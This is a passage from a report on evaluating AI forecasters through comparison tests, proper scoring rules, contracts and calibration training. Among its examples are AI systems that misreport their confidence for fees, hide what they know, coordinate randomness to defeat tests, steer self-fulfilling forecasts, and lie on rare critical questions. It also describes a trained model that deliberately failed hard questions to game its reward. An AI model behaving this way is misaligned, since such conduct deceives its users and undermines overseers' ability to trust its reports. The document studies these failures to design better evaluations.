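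The test assumes that one of the two forecasters, the expert, knows the process. Whatever strategy the other forecaster uses, there is some process under which it will probably lose. It can avoid losing only by forecasting almost as well as the expert. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) note in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* that its forecasts must be close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods, which is the same for every process.

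A forecaster can achieve this by learning. Suppose the expert knows that a coin is fair, while the rival starts by treating all biases as equally likely and learns from each flip. The expert's likelihood can be at most about 8 times the rival's after 100 flips, and about 80 times after 10,000. By then the rival's forecasts are typically within about half a percentage point of 50%, so a tester who followed the wrong forecaster would lose very little.

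A verdict that only names the winner doesn't show how narrow the win was. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 50% chance on the first day, the other gives it 100%, and they agree from then on. If it rains on the first day, the second forecaster has twice the likelihood forever, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test always selects it. If the first forecaster is right, this mistake happens half the time. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, therefore rank the first forecaster by

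f / (f + g),

where f and g are the two likelihoods so far. The ranking is 1/3 in this example. It equals the probability that the first forecaster is right, for a tester who began with even odds and was sure that one of the two was right.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky derive this formula from three requirements:

- The ranking doesn't depend on which forecaster is which.
- If the ranking settles below some small number ε on a set of records, the first forecaster must have given that set at most ε/(1 − ε) times the probability that the second gave it.
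- If a forecaster gives some event a sufficiently higher probability than its rival does, it must also give some probability to the event occurring and the ranking ending up in its favor.

Any ranking that meets all three has the same limit as theirs, except on records to which both forecasters give zero probability.

### When a comparison can be certain

Kavaler and Smorodinsky call a comparison *ideal* for a set of forecasting strategies if, for any two different strategies in the set, whichever one matches the process ends up with a ranking of 1, with probability 1. They prove that an ideal comparison exists exactly when every two strategies in the set are *mutually singular*, meaning that some collection of infinite records has probability 1 under one strategy and 0 under the other.

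Coins with different biases satisfy this condition, because their long-run frequencies of heads differ. Two forecasters who say 50% and 60% on the first day and agree on every later day don't satisfy it, because no amount of later data can show who was right about the first day.

An ideal comparison exists even for a coin whose bias is either 40% or 60%, a class that isn't testable with only one forecaster. An uninformed forecaster who guesses the wrong bias loses to an expert in the long run. If the guess is right, the two make the same forecasts, so the tester can safely follow either.

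A high ranking shows only that one forecaster did better than the other. If two forecasters keep giving a fair coin a 60% and a 10% chance of heads, the one who says 60% will come to rank higher, although both are wrong.

### Cross-calibration

Feinberg and Stewart's test, called *cross-calibration*, can fail both forecasters. The tester divides the range from 0 to 100% into at least five equal intervals, and each forecaster names an interval every day. The tester groups the days by the pair of forecasts. A forecaster passes if, for every pair that occurs infinitely often, the frequency of rain on those days converges to a value within the interval that this forecaster named. If one forecaster keeps saying 40% on days when the other says 30%, the frequency on those days can't match both, so at least one fails.

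The test can catch the insincere forecaster from the first section. That forecaster knows the chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one, but announces 60% or 40%, chosen partly at random. The table covers 300 hypothetical days on which both this forecaster and an honest one with the same knowledge made forecasts.

| Honest forecaster | Insincere forecaster | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain |
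|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 20% | 60% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated when judged alone. For example, the insincere one said 60% on 150 days, and it rained on 90 of them. But when the tester checks each row separately, the honest forecaster is right in all four, and the insincere one is wrong by 20 or 40 percentage points in each.

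An expert who reports the true chances passes the cross-calibration test with probability 1, whatever the other forecasters do, and doesn't have to supply a complete theory. When such an expert is present, an uninformed forecaster fails with probability 1 unless the true process belongs to a topologically small set. Unlike the likelihood comparison, cross-calibration sets no fixed limit on how long that failure takes. It also needs a lot of data, because two forecasters who each use ten intervals can produce 100 pairs, so 1,000 questions could average only ten per pair.

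Two honest forecasters can both fail a test that compares them if each knows only part of the truth. Suppose one sees the air pressure and the other sees the humidity, and each reading is equally likely to favor rain or not, independently of the other. The chance of rain is 90% if both readings favor it, 50% if one does and 10% if neither does. Each forecaster honestly says 70% when their own reading favors rain and 30% when it doesn't, and each is calibrated when tested alone. But it rains on 90% of the days when both say 70%, so both fail a test that checks their calibration on those days.

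If neither forecaster is an expert, one of them can still pass by tailoring a strategy to the other's. Feinberg and Stewart show that if two uninformed forecasters randomize independently, they can both pass a stricter version of the test only on a topologically small set of weather sequences. To pass together, they must name the same interval on all but finitely many days. They can do that only if, from some day on, both are very likely to follow the same deterministic rule, and every deterministic rule fails the calibration test on most sequences, in the topological sense. The stricter version also fails some experts, because it assigns each boundary between intervals to only one interval. If the true chance stays below 20% but approaches it, for example, the frequency converges to 20%, which belongs to the next interval up.

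### Choosing a rival for an AI system

Comparing an AI system with another copy of itself adds nothing. If the two copies give the same forecasts, the likelihood ranking stays at one half, and cross-calibration becomes the ordinary calibration test, which an uninformed forecaster can pass. If the copies sample their answers at random, they will sometimes disagree, but the disagreements won't reflect any difference in knowledge.

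Forecasters can also defeat Feinberg and Stewart's test if they can correlate their random choices, because they can then act as a single forecaster. Two AI systems might do this without exchanging messages, for instance by deriving the same apparently random numbers from the date or the wording of the question. Feinberg and Stewart suggest that a tester might be able to give forecasters a reason to break such an agreement, but they leave the question open.

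Models from different developers may share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. Comparing the models with each other doesn't reveal these shared mistakes. If both models assign a 70% chance to events whose true chance is 50%, their likelihoods stay equal however the events turn out.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how similar the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were on 568 questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster.

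The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two models' errors on the same question are correlated partly because they share an outcome. On questions with a true chance of 50%, two forecasters whose misjudgments were independent and typically about 27 percentage points would show the same correlation. A better sign of shared mistakes is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is hard to attribute to chance over 568 questions.

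*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of shared outcomes by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were more accurate. So the models that would make the best-informed rivals may also be the least independent. Some of this agreement may arise because better models choose wrong answers that are closer to correct.

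Human experts are a more independent comparison, and the best AI systems have only recently caught up with them. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems on Metaculus. The professionals led by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system in summer 2026, and a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professional team by about 12 points.

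Other comparisons have had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. (De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters.) In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. It is less clear how well AI forecasters do on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

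Human forecasters are therefore suitable rivals for now, though Alexander notes that hiring a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The evaluator also has to keep the human forecasts from the AI system. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may find human forecasts in its training data or through a search engine and copy them. Even without copying, the AI system may share some of the human forecasters' biases. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had overestimated the likelihood of events in roughly the same subjects as the models did. That comparison covers only five subjects, so the resemblance could be chance.

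If AI systems extend their lead over human forecasters, comparing the two will no longer expose an AI system that misreports what it knows. Suppose the true chance each day is 80% or 20%, the AI system knows which, and the best human can only say 50%. The system could say 60% and 40% instead, hiding much of what it knows. After 100 days, the probability its forecasts gave to the observed sequence of outcomes would still typically be about 25,000 times the probability the human's gave.

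### Contests for first place

Ranking forecasters also changes what they have reason to report. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster can improve its chance of coming first by betting on a single event that affects many questions. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning.

Their example uses coins, but an election works equally well. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and an evaluator asks 20 questions in one batch, each about whether an event will happen in the following year. Each event has a two-thirds chance if the first party wins and a one-third chance if the second wins, and the events are independent given the election result. An honest forecaster says 50% for each. Two others gamble, one assuming the first party will win and the other assuming the second will.

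The evaluator uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that adds up the logarithms of the probabilities a forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecaster | Stated chance | Comes first if this many events happen | Chance of coming first | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on the first party | 67% | 12 to 20 | 41% | −15.0 |
| Bets on the second party | 33% | 0 to 8 | 41% | −15.0 |
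| Honest | 50% | 9 to 11 | 18% | −13.9 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but the lowest chance of coming first. With 100 questions, its chance falls to about 4%, because more questions make it clearer which gambler guessed the election correctly.

The same problem affects Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, because the forecaster with the best logarithmic score also has the highest likelihood. Revealing the outcomes one at a time helps only partly. The honest forecaster can then infer from the early outcomes which party won, and its likelihood is always the average of the two gamblers' likelihoods. That average is at least half the better gambler's likelihood, but it can't exceed both gamblers' likelihoods. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's ranking would still give the honest forecaster at least 1/3 against either gambler, so an evaluator who looked at the size of the gap would not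 dismiss it.

A contest can favor overconfident systems even if none of them is trying to win. If an evaluator compares many models with different biases, the top scorer is likely to be one whose bias happened to match events, and its score will overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models deliberately gamble in this way, since their answers are often too inconsistent with one another to form a single bet.

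Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a different starting date, so that no single election affects them all. A gambler would have only a 1 in 16 chance of guessing four elections correctly. But if 16 systems gambled independently, on average one would guess all four, so the evaluator needs more periods as the number of entrants grows. She can also remove the prize for coming first and reward each system only for its own score.

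## Scoring rules and contracts

An evaluator who rewards each system for its own score doesn't need a pass mark. She can base the reward on the system's forecast and the outcome, and design it so that lying lowers the reward on average.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster can never improve its expected score by stating something other than what it believes. It is *strictly proper* if every other statement makes the expected score worse. Most calibration measures lack this property, but the squared error from earlier sections, known as the Brier score, has it. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and states r has an expected penalty of

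p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the added penalty for misstating the belief. The second is the forecaster's own uncertainty, which stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.28 for reporting 80%.

Every proper score corresponds to a convex curve that gives an honest forecaster's expected score at each belief. A lie lowers the expected score by the gap, at the true belief, between the curve and its tangent at the stated probability. The reduction is larger where the curve bends more sharply. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the logarithmic curve bends most near 0 and 100%.

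### The price of a small lie

A proper score guarantees honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing else. Suppose it also gains b × d from moving its report by d, and the score has weight s. The lie then brings a net gain of

b × d − s × d²,

which is largest at d = b/(2s).

For example, an AI system might tell users its chance of completing a task and earn another 10 cents in expected fees for each extra percentage point it reports, so b is $10. The system believes the chance is 60% and pays a penalty of s times its squared error.

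| Weight of the score (s) | Best report | Expected gain in fees | Expected cost in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 80% | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| $100 | 65% | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| $1,000 | 60.5% | $0.05 | $0.025 |

Small lies cost almost nothing because the fees grow in proportion to the lie, while the cost grows with its square. At a weight of $100, the first percentage point of exaggeration earns 10 cents and costs 1 cent. Raising the weight makes the most profitable lie smaller but never removes it. The lie is also hard to detect in the data. Over 400 questions with a true chance of 60%, luck alone typically moves the observed frequency by about 2.5 points, so an exaggeration of 5 points would barely stand out.

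The logarithmic score protects better than the Brier score against lies about unlikely events. Suppose the system believes there is a 7% chance of a serious failure and gains 10 cents for each percentage point by which it understates this. If each score is multiplied by $100, the system maximizes its expected payoff by reporting 2% under the Brier score and about 6.4% under the logarithmic score.

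If the fee depends on a decision, the system lies only when the lie changes that decision. Suppose users delegate a task only if the stated chance is at least 70%, and each delegation is worth $1 to the system. At a weight of $100, a lie of 10 points costs the system exactly $1. It therefore says 70% whenever it believes the chance is between 60% and 70%, and is honest otherwise.

Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes removing the forecaster's outside interest instead of offering a larger reward for honesty. The tester deducts from the forecaster's pay whatever it gains from the decision its report leads to, so she has to know what each decision is worth to it. Boutilier shows that if she knows each value only to within a range of width δ, no lie can gain the forecaster more than 2δ. With a Brier score of weight s, a profitable lie can then differ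 from the forecaster's true belief by at most √(2δ/s), which is 10 percentage points if δ is 50 cents and s is $100.

### Contracts that every expert would accept

A proper score doesn't keep uninformed forecasters away, because one who always says 50% has a Brier penalty of exactly 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose the tester pays 0.25 minus the penalty and charges an entry fee of 0.01. An honest expert who knows that the chance is p then expects to earn

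(p − 0.5)² − 0.01.

An expert who knows that the chance is 80% expects to gain 0.08. The best result that a forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee is a loss of 0.01, so it refuses the contract if it judges by the worst case. But an expert who knows that the chance is between 40% and 60% also refuses.

No other contract does better. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) prove in *Contracts and uncertainty* that if a contract gives experts at least some fixed expected profit whatever the true chance is, an uninformed forecaster can also secure a profit on average, whatever the outcome. The proof uses the same minimax argument, with money in place of passing a test.

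In one of their examples, a forecaster who announces 100% earns 1.1 if the event happens and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. The payments for announcing 0% are the reverse, and other announcements have their own payments. An expert who announces the true chance always expects to earn at least 0.1. Any single announcement by an uninformed forecaster would lose money on average under some true chance. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, it earns 0.35 on average whether or not the event happens.

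The result also covers contracts that make payments over an unlimited number of periods, as long as the payments are bounded and the forecaster values later money less. The earlier contract based on the global category test, with a fee worth 1 and a penalty worth 20, falls outside the result only because its penalty is worth 20 no matter how late it comes. If the forecaster discounted the future, the fine would have to grow without limit as the delay increased to keep that value.

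Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, question whether the tester needs to attract every expert. An expert who knows only that the chance is 50% may tell her nothing that changes her decision. They show that the tester can screen out uninformed forecasters if the true probabilities come from a set that meets certain conditions related to convexity. In the entry-fee example, suppose the true chance is never between 40% and 60% but averages 50%. Every expert then accepts, and a forecaster who knows only the average expects to lose.

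The same approach works for the coin whose bias is either 40% or 60%, which isn't testable with a pass-or-fail verdict on one forecaster. After enough flips, the tester can pay 1 for naming the right bias and charge 2 for naming the wrong one. An expert earns almost 1, and a guesser loses 0.5 on average.

### Experts who can learn more

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (September 2026), Whitmeyer and Zhang found another exception by changing the definition of an expert. Their expert may start out knowing no more than anyone else but, unlike an uninformed forecaster, can learn more before reporting.

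Under the contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a fine if that outcome occurs. In one example, a treatment has a 75% chance of success under one of two possible models and a 75% chance of failure under the other. A pilot study identifies the right model 75% of the time.

A forecaster who thinks the models equally likely has a 1/2 chance of paying the fine, whichever outcome it names. An expert can run the study first and name the outcome that the study makes less likely. That outcome occurs if the study is right and the treatment defies the model, or if the study is wrong and the treatment follows the model:

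3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

Suppose the fine is $100, the study costs $5 and the payment is $45. The undecided expert expects to pay $37.50 in fines and $5 for the study, which leaves a profit of $2.50. An uninformed forecaster with the same beliefs expects to pay $50 in fines, for a net loss of $5, so it refuses the contract.

An uninformed forecaster with a stronger opinion still accepts the contract. If it believes, rightly or wrongly, that success has a 40% chance, it names success and expects a profit of $5. Only forecasters who give both outcomes a probability between 45% and 55% decline, so an uninformed forecaster may accept just because it is overconfident.

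Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract makes every uninformed forecaster refuse while every expert accepts. An uninformed forecaster might hold any belief that an expert might hold before or after the study. If accepting the contract lost money at every such belief, the expert would lose money too, whatever the study found.

The tester also needs to know roughly what the study costs and how much it helps. With a fine of $100, the study saves the expert $12.50, so the expert won't run it if it costs more than that. The tester can raise the fine, but no single contract works for every cost. The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about average profit, so a large fine might deter a cautious expert.

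Accepting the contract is evidence of the expert's ability, but not of its honesty. After the study, the undecided expert gives one outcome a 5/8 chance and the other 3/8. Naming the less likely outcome raises the expected fine by $25, so an expert with more than $25 to gain from misleading the tester would name that outcome.

### From payment to training reward

A developer can use a score as a training reward for a language model, which can't collect a payment. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not the model wants the reward.

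The developer can also let the model abstain. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz, due to Kalai and colleagues, that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

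Now suppose the developer draws t at random, with density 2(1 − t), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. Its average reward for a stated confidence c is 1 − (1 − c)² if its answer is correct and −c² if it is wrong. This is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on this reward. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. An honest model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it gains by finding better answers as well as by stating its confidence correctly.

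Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE fell to 0.03. On mathematics, the Brier penalty cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and a version that first learned from 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated. The improvement only partly carried over to six datasets outside the HotpotQA training, where the average ECE was 0.21 with the Brier penalty, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model.

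The point awarded for a correct answer is essential. Under the Brier penalty alone, an honest model's expected score is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This score is highest when p is 0 or 1. On a hard question, a model can most easily get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, learned to do this. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

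| Questions | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and double-weight Brier | Brier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

With a double-weight penalty, the expected reward is 2p² − p, where p is the probability that the model's answer is correct. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model can earn a higher reward by deliberately failing on hard questions, but not on easy ones. Compared with training on correctness alone, the model lost 54% of its correct answers on hard questions, 45% on medium ones and 16% on easy ones. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which was honest and perfectly calibrated but useless.

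### Training on real events

A model that forecasts news events usually can't sabotage their outcomes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about events that had already happened, using only news from before each event. They repeated the training with five strictly proper scores and tested each version on 965 further questions. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

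| Training reward | Brier penalty | ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five scores reward the same honest report, yet they produced different forecasters. The Beta(8,8) score penalizes a small misstatement of a probability near 50% over 1,000 times as much as one near 10%, which may explain why this version's calibration hardly improved. However, Turtel and colleagues ran most versions only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

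Forecasting the overall frequency of 28.5% for every question would have given a Brier penalty of 0.204. The trained models had lower penalties, so their forecasts contained real information. But the Brier penalty is a poor way to detect lies. Misstating every forecast by about 2 percentage points would raise it by only 0.0005, which is as much as the logarithmic and Brier versions differ.

The training algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper score. GRPO, a common method, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division can change which probability the training favors.

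Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's answers cluster around 70%. Under the Brier score, raising the answer slightly gains 0.6 times the increase if the event happens and loses 1.4 times the increase if it doesn't. The expected gain and loss balance, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss the same size. Since the event happens more often than not, training then keeps pushing the answer up, which makes the model overconfident.

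Ye and colleagues left out the division and trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same events on several dates. Its Brier penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on a second. These penalties are higher because many questions have several possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771 on the first benchmark. The researchers also swapped which model gathered the evidence and which one read it, and found that training had improved both steps. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that forecasts also improved when a model trained day by day on live questions.

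These experiments compare statements with outcomes, so they show better calibration and accuracy but don't directly measure honesty. Ye and colleagues define a "reporting gap" between the model's forecast and the best forecast from the evidence it found. A model that misjudged the evidence and honestly reported its forecast could have the same gap as one that judged the evidence correctly and lied. A developer can also improve calibration without changing the model. In the HotpotQA experiment, a separate classifier that estimated whether each answer was right reached an ECE of 0.07. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing training on proper scores with such external corrections, using the same data and computing power.

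The experiments also don't show how a trained model behaves when it could gain from reporting a false number. Arghal and colleagues' model overstated its confidence to earn fees, and nobody has yet shown that training on a proper score would prevent this. According to the distortion formula, whether it did would depend on how much weight the training still carried relative to the fees. The reward also doesn't apply to questions that nobody scores.

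### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

The models that answered "Unknown" made their own forecasts come true. Forecasts about the world can also be self-fulfilling if people act on them, and a proper scoring rule may then reward a false report.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a *fixed point* if the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. In their example, a newspaper's AI system announces the chance r of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance becomes

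f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, so the system could honestly announce any of them. The table adds two dishonest announcements and gives the expected Brier penalty for each.

| Announced chance | True chance afterwards | Honest | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | No | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.240 |
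| 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | No | 0.054 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one very likely. It can have this incentive without wanting the bank to fail, because an outcome close to certain is easier to predict and so earns a better score.

The problem remains when the influence is weak and there is only one honest answer. Suppose the honest forecast is 70%, and every point added to the announcement raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The best-scoring announcement is about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the announcement and the true chance is at most L × |r − 0.5|, where r is the announced probability and L is the most that the true chance can move per point of change in the announcement. The gap in this example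 equals that limit.

They also show that, on yes-or-no questions, a tester who knows a limit on the influence can design a score that makes the error as small as she likes. But the penalty for a given misstatement then varies enormously across the probability scale, so a model trained on that score might forecast poorly where the penalty is low. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate in a theoretical model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

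Changing the training procedure can work better than changing the score. The developer can collect outcomes under the current forecasts, train the model to predict those outcomes as if they were fixed, and repeat. This procedure doesn't reward the model for making events more predictable. In the bank example, a system that starts by announcing 30% moves to 24.6% and eventually to 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

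*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. Each forecaster's reward is its score minus its rival's, so neither gains by making the outcome easier for both to predict. The paper also discusses forecasts of what would happen under each of several decisions. If the tester picks the option with the best forecast, she never sees the outcomes of the others, and a forecaster may gain by misreporting. Earlier work found that she can restore the incentive to be accurate by choosing at random, giving every option some chance, but she must then sometimes take an option she believes is worse.

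An evaluator can avoid the problem by using questions that have already resolved, as Turtel and colleagues did, or by sealing the forecasts until the outcomes are known. Sealing prevents a forecast from influencing the event, but it also prevents anyone from using the forecast to prepare.

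## Rare lies and unresolved questions

A proper score penalizes a lie only on the question where the forecaster tells it, but evaluators usually average scores over many questions. Suppose an AI system reports its true belief on 999 of 1,000 questions and misstates it by 50 percentage points on the other. The lie raises the expected Brier penalty on that question by 0.5² = 0.25, which raises the average over all 1,000 by 0.00025.

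Luck moves the average penalty far more than rare lies do. If every true chance is either 80% or 20%, an honest system has an average penalty of 0.16, give or take about 0.008. Even an evaluator who knew the 0.16 exactly would need several million questions to detect a system that kept lying on one question in 1,000. That lie could still be on the question that matters, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release.

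### Catching a lie in one category

An evaluator who suspects that the system lies on a particular kind of question can test those questions separately. Suppose the system gives each event in a category a 60% chance when it knows the chance is 50%. Over 200 questions, she expects 120 of the events to happen if the forecasts are right and 100 if the system is lying. She could reject the forecasts if at most 106 or at least 134 of the events happen. She would then wrongly reject a correct 60% forecast about 5% of the time and catch the lie about 80% of the time, which are the rates statisticians usually aim for.

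| True chance | Stated chance | Resolved questions | Events that lead to rejection | Wrongly rejects a true forecast | Catches the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 200 | 106 or fewer, 134 or more | 5% | 82% |
| 50% | 55% | 800 | 412 or fewer, 468 or more | 5% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 300 | 2 or more | 4% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 600 | 3 or more | 2% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 3,000 | 2 or more | 4% | 80% |

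For a 1% risk stated as 0.1%, 300 questions are just enough for the test, and 600 make it fairly reliable. The questions have to be comparable, each with about the same 1% risk. An evaluator who sees 50 such questions a year would need 12 years to collect 600. If the questions are about accidents, she should also expect six accidents in that time.

She may not know which category to suspect. If she checks 50 categories at the 5% level, an honest system will fail two or three of them by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, she must use a 0.1% level in each category. Catching a system that states 50% probabilities as 60% then takes about 410 questions per category, or more than 20,000 in total. Developers also need more data to cover many groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that building a forecaster with a calibration error of at most ε across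 many groups takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for calibration overall.

### The verification tax

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies how hard it is to check the calibration of a system that is rarely wrong. A forecaster who gives an accident a 1% chance is 99% confident that it won't happen, so forecasts of rare risks raise the same problem. Let ε be the system's error rate and m the number of questions with known answers. The calibration gap is the system's accuracy at a given confidence minus that confidence.

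Wang proves that nobody can reliably detect a gap as large as the error rate when m × ε is well below 1. For example, a system that claims 99% accuracy might be right only 98% of the time. Fifty answers would contain no errors 61% of the time at 99% accuracy and 36% of the time at 98%, so an error-free record is only weak evidence for the claim. The threshold of 1 is only an order-of-magnitude figure. Telling these two cases apart at the usual error rates for a statistical test takes about 900 questions, which makes m × ε equal to 9.

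Measuring the calibration error takes more data than detecting that there is one. Suppose the gap changes by at most L percentage points for each point of confidence. Wang's lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimate is then, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor,

(L × ε / m)^(1/3).

For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, taking ε = 0.16 and L = 1.4 gives an uncertainty of about 0.025 for calibration, compared with about 0.006 for accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly in accuracy even when nobody can tell which is better calibrated.

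Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit. As the error rate ε falls, the bound shrinks more slowly than ε does. An evaluator would need about L/ε² questions to measure the calibration error to within ε. If L is 1, that is 10,000 questions for an error rate of 1% and a million for 0.1%.

These results assume that the outcomes are independent, that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, and that the system's confidences cluster around 1 − ε. The last assumption seems to weaken the conclusion. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a cluster centered on 1 − ε is at most 2ε wide, and a smooth gap hardly changes over such a narrow range. For such a cluster, the same calculation gives a requirement that grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so better models are still harder to audit, but by less than Wang claims.

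The smoothness assumption helps the evaluator, but a strategic forecaster has no reason to satisfy it. It could state 60.01%, then 60.02%, never repeating a number, while the true chance is 50% for some numbers and 70% for others, in no visible pattern. The outcomes would look just like those of honest 60% forecasts. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that without some smoothness, no amount of data is enough to reliably detect miscalibration. For any test that wrongly rejects calibrated systems 5% of the time, some badly calibrated system can pass about 95% of the time.

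Wang shows that if the evaluator chooses which confidence levels to test, the error falls to the order of √(ε/m), whatever L is. Choosing levels this way doesn't help if the lies depend on the subject, because a dishonest 60% forecast about one topic is mixed in with honest 60% forecasts about others.

Wang also proves that nobody can measure calibration error without knowing the true answers. Suppose a system says 99% on every question. In one world 99% of its answers are right, and in another none are. Its calibration error is 0 in the first world and 0.99 in the second, but its statements are identical in both. Any estimate based on the statements alone is therefore wrong by at least 0.495 in one of the two worlds.

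Wang applies this to AI judges and says the limit holds however capable the judge is. That is too strong for questions the judge can answer itself. If the system says that 17 × 23 = 391, there is no second world in which the answer is wrong, and a judge that can multiply can check it. For future events, the question and the forecast don't determine the outcome, so the theorem applies in full.

### Consistency checks

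When the outcome won't be known in time, an evaluator can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. Fluri and colleagues proposed such checks in 2023 and found that GPT-4 broke simple rules, such as that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten rules and published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. One rule is that an event can't be more likely than something it implies. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a 40% chance to one event and 50% to another that can't happen without the first, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

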